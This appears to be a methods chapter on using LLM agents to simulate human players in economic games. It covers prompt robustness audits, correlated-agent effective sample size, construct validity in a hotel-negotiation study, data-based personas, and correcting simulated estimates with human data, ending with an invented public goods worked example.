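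Before looking at the results, the researcher writes down the claim, the planned changes and which results would show that the claim still holds under them. The researcher then judges the claim "robust", "scope-limited", "implementation-sensitive" or "inconclusive". For example, Ye and colleagues simulated 100 social media users who disagreed about AI regulation. The users interacted mostly with their own side only when the starting network already linked enough like-minded people. Real networks also differ in how many like-minded people they link, so the finding is scope-limited. If cooperation depends on whether a persona is written as a list, the finding is implementation-sensitive, because the layout isn't part of the situation under study.

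The effect of moral wording is harder to classify. Cooperation rose when the prompt called the two actions "cooperate fairly" and "exploit", although the payoffs were the same. Ye and colleagues treat this wording as part of the situation. That makes sense in a study of people, who also respond to moral language, but in a test of equilibrium play the rise in cooperation is a departure caused by how the game is presented.

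Repeating an audit can also produce different results. In the first study, showing GPT-5.2 agents more posts strengthened the echo chamber, while changing how often they were active had no significant effect. In the second, the number of posts had almost no effect, but how often agents were active had a clear effect. The two studies may have differed in their settings, but a single audit evidently isn't enough to establish which details can safely be ignored.

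A robust result can still be wrong about people. In Teo's public goods experiment, contributions rose at every model size, whereas human contributions fall. Varying the prompt tests only whether a finding depends on the prompt, so checking whether it is true of people requires human data.

### Choosing the target first

The same behaviour can be a success or a failure depending on the experiment's purpose, so researchers first need to decide what the agents represent.

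| Question | Benchmark | What the experiment must get right |
|---|---|---|
| How will people behave? | People in the same or a similar game | Differences between people and their reactions to one another, as well as the average |
| How will deployed agents behave? | The same agents in real use | The exact model, instructions, tools and likely opponents |
| Can the model play the equilibrium? | The equilibrium | A clear instruction to maximise the stated payoffs, and enough trials to estimate a mixed strategy |

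The target also determines which tools and reasoning modes the agents should have. A random-number tool greatly improved play in matching pennies, so a test of a deployed agent should include one if the product does. A simulation of penalty takers shouldn't, because football players don't have one on the pitch. If the aim is to reproduce human choices, a reasoning mode that brings a model closer to equilibrium may make it less useful.

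When a deployed agent moves to a new model version, the developer has to run the tests again, because the new version may behave differently. Earlier results may be of little use, as the fall in cooperation across OpenAI's Mini models showed. When a study uses models to simulate people, an upgrade should make little difference, because the people haven't changed. If the conclusion changes, it was partly about the old model. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends registering the exact version, temperature and prompt variations in advance. Open models make exact reruns easier, because a company can change or withdraw a model that it hosts.

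### Prompts that separate one departure from another

Counterbalancing labels and order keeps a preference for the first option out of the average, but the preference remains in each game, and in matching pennies it can look like random play. Researchers should therefore report results for each order and each label as well as the overall average.

The language of the prompt is also worth varying, although the examples in TRAILS don't include it. *FAIRGAME* ran its games in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin, with native speakers correcting machine translations. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 tended to cooperate more in English in the prisoner's dilemma, while all four models cooperated most in French in the Battle of the Sexes. Mistral Large varied most between languages. These models date from 2024 or earlier. With only one translation per language, the experiment also can't separate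 the effect of French from the effect of particular French words. Two independent translations into each language would help. In a study of people, the human data should come from speakers of the language in the prompt.

Models can recognize a familiar game even when its story changes. *FAIRGAME* also recast the prisoner's dilemma as plane-crash survivors deciding whether to hunt together, with no numbers. Cooperation stayed high, and the models identified the game when asked. A better test changes the payoffs so that the textbook answer is wrong. In the usual version, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 and mutual defection earns each 1, while a lone defector earns 5 and a lone cooperator 0. Raising the payoff for mutual cooperation to 6 and the lone cooperator's to 2 makes cooperation the dominant strategy, so a model that still defects is probably reciting the textbook answer. This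 test wouldn't detect a model that cooperates regardless of the payoffs. Randomly generated payoff tables with neutral labels test for both behaviors.

When a model plays badly, the next step is to test separately how well it chooses a strategy and how well it carries one out, as Foster did with matching pennies. If it follows the probabilities it is given but proposes the wrong ones itself, it may have miscalculated, misjudged its opponent or pursued another goal.

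Asking for the model's beliefs narrows this down further, but the question can change the choice. GPT-4, for example, began taking turns only after Akata and colleagues asked it to predict its opponent's move. This problem is hard to avoid with people, but with a model the experimenter can duplicate the conversation just before the choice and ask one copy for a prediction and the other for a move. If the move is the best reply to the prediction, any mistake is in the belief. If it isn't, the experimenter can state the opponent's strategy and see whether the move improves.

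Experiments should test the model against copies of itself, other models and scripted players, and also against recorded human play if the simulation is meant to represent people. *Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) gives the example of two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. An opponent who walks away when threatened would reveal the difference between them.

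### Why a hundred agents may be worth three

Simulations often treat each agent as a separate participant, which makes the results look much more precise than they are. Suppose every pair of agents has correlation r, because a fraction r of the variance in their choices comes from something they all share, such as the model or the prompt. If one agent's choice has variance σ², the average of N agents has variance

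$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,\bigl[1+(N-1)\,r\bigr].$$

For N independent agents the variance would be σ²/N, so the N correlated agents are worth

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. With r = 0.3, a hundred agents are worth about 3.3. More agents hardly help, because the value can never exceed 1/r, which is also about 3.3. Survey statisticians have long used the same correction for interviews with people from the same household or village.

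The GPT-5.2 results suggest how large r can be. Suppose half of all reasonable persona formats led to 98 percent cooperation, as the paragraph did, and half to 23 percent, as the list did. The format would then account for about 59 percent of the variance in individual choices, and a hundred choices made under one format would estimate the average cooperation rate across formats less precisely than two choices made under independently drawn formats.

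In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) measured this kind of correlation in a task without opponents. Seven open models judged whether an answer matched a reference answer, ten times for each item. On the main set of items, ten judgements gave as much information as between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Game play may be more or less correlated, so each experiment needs its own estimate.

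Whether agents count as independent also depends on the research question. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that repeated answers in fresh conversations may well be independent draws from one model's possible answers. A hundred runs can therefore give a precise estimate of how one model responds to one prompt. They are much weaker evidence of how it would respond to another reasonable prompt, and they can't replace a sample of a hundred people.

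Researchers should therefore spend their budget on more prompt wordings before more repetitions of each. If agents' choices correlate at r = 0.3 because they share a wording, ten agents on each of ten unrelated wordings give about as much information as 27 independent agents, while a hundred agents on one wording give about as much as 3.3. When agents interact, the whole group counts as one observation, because each member's choices affect the others'.

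Using different models helps less than one might hope, because they learn from much of the same text. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models classifying software together provided about as much information as 1.6 independent evaluations. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because it counts all agreement between the models as duplication, even when they agree because they are right.

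### Whether the simulation contains what it claims to study

An experiment has construct validity if it contains the thing its conclusion is about. For instance, a study of how profit-seeking sellers respond to a rule needs sellers that seek profit. In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, Zhu and Chang (2026) found that one of their own simulations lacked construct validity.

Zhu and Chang simulated a buyer negotiating with a hotel over a room and extras such as breakfast. They tested whether two marketplace rules would raise welfare, the buyer's and seller's combined gain. One rule stopped sellers from asking about the buyer's budget, and the other stopped them from forcing extras into the basic package. In tests with small and mid-sized Qwen2.5 models from 2024, the two rules together at first appeared to raise welfare at every model size.

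| | 1.5B | 3B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare gain from the rules, first version | +87.4 | +35.0 | +28.8 |
| After giving both conditions the same procedure | +7.2 | −13.9 | +23.8 |

The first version of the experiment changed both the rules and the buyer's options. The buyer could drop individual extras when the rules were in place, but otherwise had to accept or reject the whole package. Once both conditions let the buyer choose extras, most of the gain disappeared for the smallest model, and the sign of the effect reversed for the middle-sized model. Only the middle-sized model's result was statistically distinguishable from zero.

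Random variation had also inflated the largest gains. Zhu and Chang took the four buyer types that gained most in the 14-billion-parameter model and ran each three more times under each condition. The average gain fell from 229 to 37.6, with an interval from −34 to 109. Picking the largest results from single runs selects for luck as well as real effects, even at the low temperature of 0.2.

It was also unclear whether the sellers were seeking profit. When a prompt pushed them harder towards profit, they asked more questions about the buyer's budget, but their average profit fell from 57.5 to 33.8. The test had only three types of buyer, so it doesn't prove that the prompt backfired, but it gives no assurance that the prompt worked.

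Tests with scripted sellers showed that the rules can raise or lower welfare, depending on what kind of seller the model is. Without the rules, a program that maximised profit already offered the package with the largest combined gain and kept all of that gain. Adding the rules gave buyers 44 more, but the seller lost 68.5, so welfare fell by 24.5. Another program forced buyers to take extras that cost more than they were worth. With that seller, the rules again gave buyers 44 more, but welfare rose by 18.7. The original simulation couldn't establish which kind of seller the model is.

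Zhu and Chang suggest four checks before drawing a policy conclusion. Agents should respond to their stated incentives, the conditions should differ only in the policy, the effect should be larger than the variation between runs, and the accounts should separate new gains from transfers. A study that fails the second check is invalid. One with too little data is inconclusive, which is not the same as finding no effect. The first version of their own study was invalid, and the corrected version was inconclusive.

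Scripted players would be easy to add to almost any of the experiments in earlier sections. If a measure of cooperation doesn't correctly identify a program that plays tit-for-tat, there is little point in applying it to a language model.

### Making agents more like people

Personas based on real data are the most direct way to restore some of the variety that copies of one model lack. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino, 2025) gave 1,000 agents the measured traits of 1,000 Americans, including altruism, patience and willingness to punish. The agents then played the ultimatum game with 100 coins. The table shows how far their choices were from those of people in a separate experiment, with lower numbers being closer. The two roles use different measures, so figures can be compared only within a role.

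| | Proposer, no persona | Proposer, 6 traits | Proposer, 21 traits | Responder, no persona | Responder, 6 traits | Responder, 21 traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.13 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.25 | 1.08 | 1.09 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.49 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

The personas helped responders much more than proposers. A responder sees the offer and only has to decide whether to accept it, and several of the traits describe which offers a person would find acceptable. A proposer has to predict what the other player will accept. Personas of this kind seem better at changing an agent's goals than its beliefs about others.

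Some of the proposers' improvement may come from variety alone. Without personas, all 1,000 proposers had the same prompt at temperature zero, so they had almost no way to differ. Shuffling the traits between agents would show whether realistic combinations matter. Kitadai and colleagues tested only one game and didn't compare personas with further training. The best number of traits depended on the model, and a researcher needs human data to find it.

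Training on human choices goes further. Marcel Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, the version of Llama 3.1 tuned on psychology experiments, on participants and experiments it hadn't seen. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, classify this as heuristic validation, where success in some experiments is the reason for trusting a model in others. Such success doesn't guarantee that the model will match people in the next experiment. Predicting a person's next choice from their real history is also easier than simulating a whole game, where each wrong choice becomes part of the history for later rounds. Binz and colleagues also checked how Centaur behaves when it continues from its own choices, and anyone using such a model in a repeated game should do the same.

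The decision models that Saxena and colleagues tested came closer than language models to the spread of human choices, but in the economic games they were worse at picking the most common human answer. A researcher might therefore prefer a language model for predicting the typical choice and a decision model for predicting the whole distribution.

Mixing several models, temperatures or types of player can also restore some variety, as it did in Teo's beauty contest. But the mixed population should match how people respond to one another as well as how much they vary. Adding random players to the network experiment didn't achieve this.

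For some purposes a fitted behavioural model is a better baseline than Nash equilibrium. For example, the quantal response player from the first section, who expects the other player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma to cooperate half the time, defects 57 percent of the time when λ is 0.2. If all the payoffs double and the expectation stays the same, the formula predicts 65 percent, while the equilibrium rate is 100 percent in both cases. An experimenter can fit λ on one set of games, fix it and test whether it predicts choices in others. The predictions may fail, since Jia and colleagues' estimates of reasoning depth varied widely between games for the same model, but the test would show this.

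Simple rules can also replace language models in parts of a simulation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used language models to simulate AI companies, regulators and funders, but fixed rules for consumers, scoring and the market. Another run could replace the remaining language models with rules too. If the result remains the same, it comes from the structure of the simulation and not from how the models reason. Dave and colleagues treat their findings as hypotheses to test, which seems right for a system with no human equivalent to compare against.

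### Correcting the results with human data

None of these remedies guarantees that the agents will be right in a new situation. Hullman and colleagues report that in one set of 156 published experiments, models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that weren't significant in people. They therefore recommend uncorrected simulations for exploration, such as finding confusing instructions or choosing between designs. To confirm a hypothesis, they favour combining simulated answers with human ones.

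Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, explain how to do this. The researcher collects model answers for every case and human answers for a random sample of cases. The sample shows the model's average error, which the researcher subtracts:

$$\text{corrected estimate} = \bar f_{\text{all}} - \overline{(f - y)}_{\text{sample}} ,$$

where f is the model's answer and y is the human one.

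They tested the method on labelling bills in the US Congress by topic. Each simulated study had model labels for 5,000 bills and human labels for 250 of them. The uncorrected estimates were often badly biased. The corrected estimates were nearly unbiased, and more precise than estimates from the human labels alone. Results were similar with 125 human labels. The test only covered labelling text, and estimates from simulated people may be harder to correct.

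The more the model's error varies between cases, the less precise the corrected estimate is. If a model always overstates contributions by 5 tokens, subtracting 5 fixes it. But if a model gives the same answer in every case, the formula reduces to the human average and the simulation adds nothing. Agents that lack human variety may therefore help little even after correction.

For simulations, Ludwig and colleagues treat each experimental design as a case, so the researcher needs many versions of an experiment and must run a random sample of them with people. A correction measured in one game may not carry over to another. In the network experiment, for example, adjusting for Llama 4's error worked well when neighbours stayed the same and badly when they changed.

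*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) recommends giving up on an uncorrected model if its estimated bias is at least as large as the effect of interest, because no number of extra runs would help. In a comparison of two policies, the bias that matters is the bias in the estimated difference between them, so a model that overstates contributions equally under both could still be useful.

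### A public goods simulation, redesigned

Suppose a housing association has a voluntary maintenance fund and wants to know whether publishing each household's payment would make people pay more. It uses the public goods game from earlier, with four players, 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4, and decides that publication is worthwhile if it raises payments by at least 2 tokens. The results below are invented.

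The first version uses 200 copies of one model and publishes the payments of half of them. Those agents pay 3 tokens more on average. The analyst treats the agents as 200 independent people, with a standard deviation of 6 tokens, and gets a 95 percent interval of 1.3 to 4.7 tokens for the difference. The association plans to go ahead, but then someone reads the prompts.

| First version | Problem | Redesign |
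|---|---|---|
| Only the publication prompt mentions paying a "fair share" | The wording changes along with the policy | The prompts differ only in who can see each payment |
| One prompt, which names the public goods game | The result may depend on the wording or on recall | Twelve prompts: three layouts, two sets of neutral labels and two orders, each used in both conditions |
| Every household is a copy with no persona | Groups lack free riders and other human types | Personas that match the mix of types found in people |
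| An unreadable reply counts as paying nothing | Errors look like free-riding | Retry, then report failures separately for each condition |
| Nobody checks understanding or beliefs | A low payment could be selfish, pessimistic or confused | Separate copies say what a free rider would earn and what they expect others to pay |

Before looking at the effect of publication, the team runs two checks. First, it replaces the agents with a program that never pays, and then with one that pays 3 tokens more when payments are public, to confirm that the analysis finds effects of 0 and 3. Second, it compares the agents' unpublished payments with human data, in which payments start at about half of the players' tokens and fall by roughly 0.9 tokens a round. If the agents' payments rise instead, the team should stop and change the agents, because whatever makes the payments rise could also distort the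 agents' response to publication.

Suppose the new agents pass and publication still raises payments by 3 tokens on average, but the effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 5 tokens. Treating the twelve prompts as the observations gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.2 to 6.2 tokens. Because this interval includes zero, the simulation alone can no longer rule out that publication has no effect.

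The team therefore writes 40 versions of the game with different group sizes, returns and numbers of rounds. It simulates all 40, averaging over the twelve prompts, and runs a random ten with people. The simulated effect averages 3.0 tokens across the 40 versions. In the ten that people also played, the effect averages 3.2 tokens for the agents and 1.4 for the people, so the agents overstate it by 1.8. Subtracting this from 3.0 gives a corrected estimate of 1.2 tokens across the 40 versions.

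If the human effects have a standard deviation of 2.5 between versions, the ten human experiments alone give an interval from −0.4 to 3.2, which is too wide to settle whether to publish. If the agents' errors have a standard deviation of 1, the corrected interval is about 0.5 to 1.9. Both intervals are rough, because ten versions is a small sample. Publication probably helps, but by less than the 2 tokens that would justify it. The association might still try publication in a few buildings, since neighbours who meet on the stairs may care more about being seen than strangers in a laboratory do.
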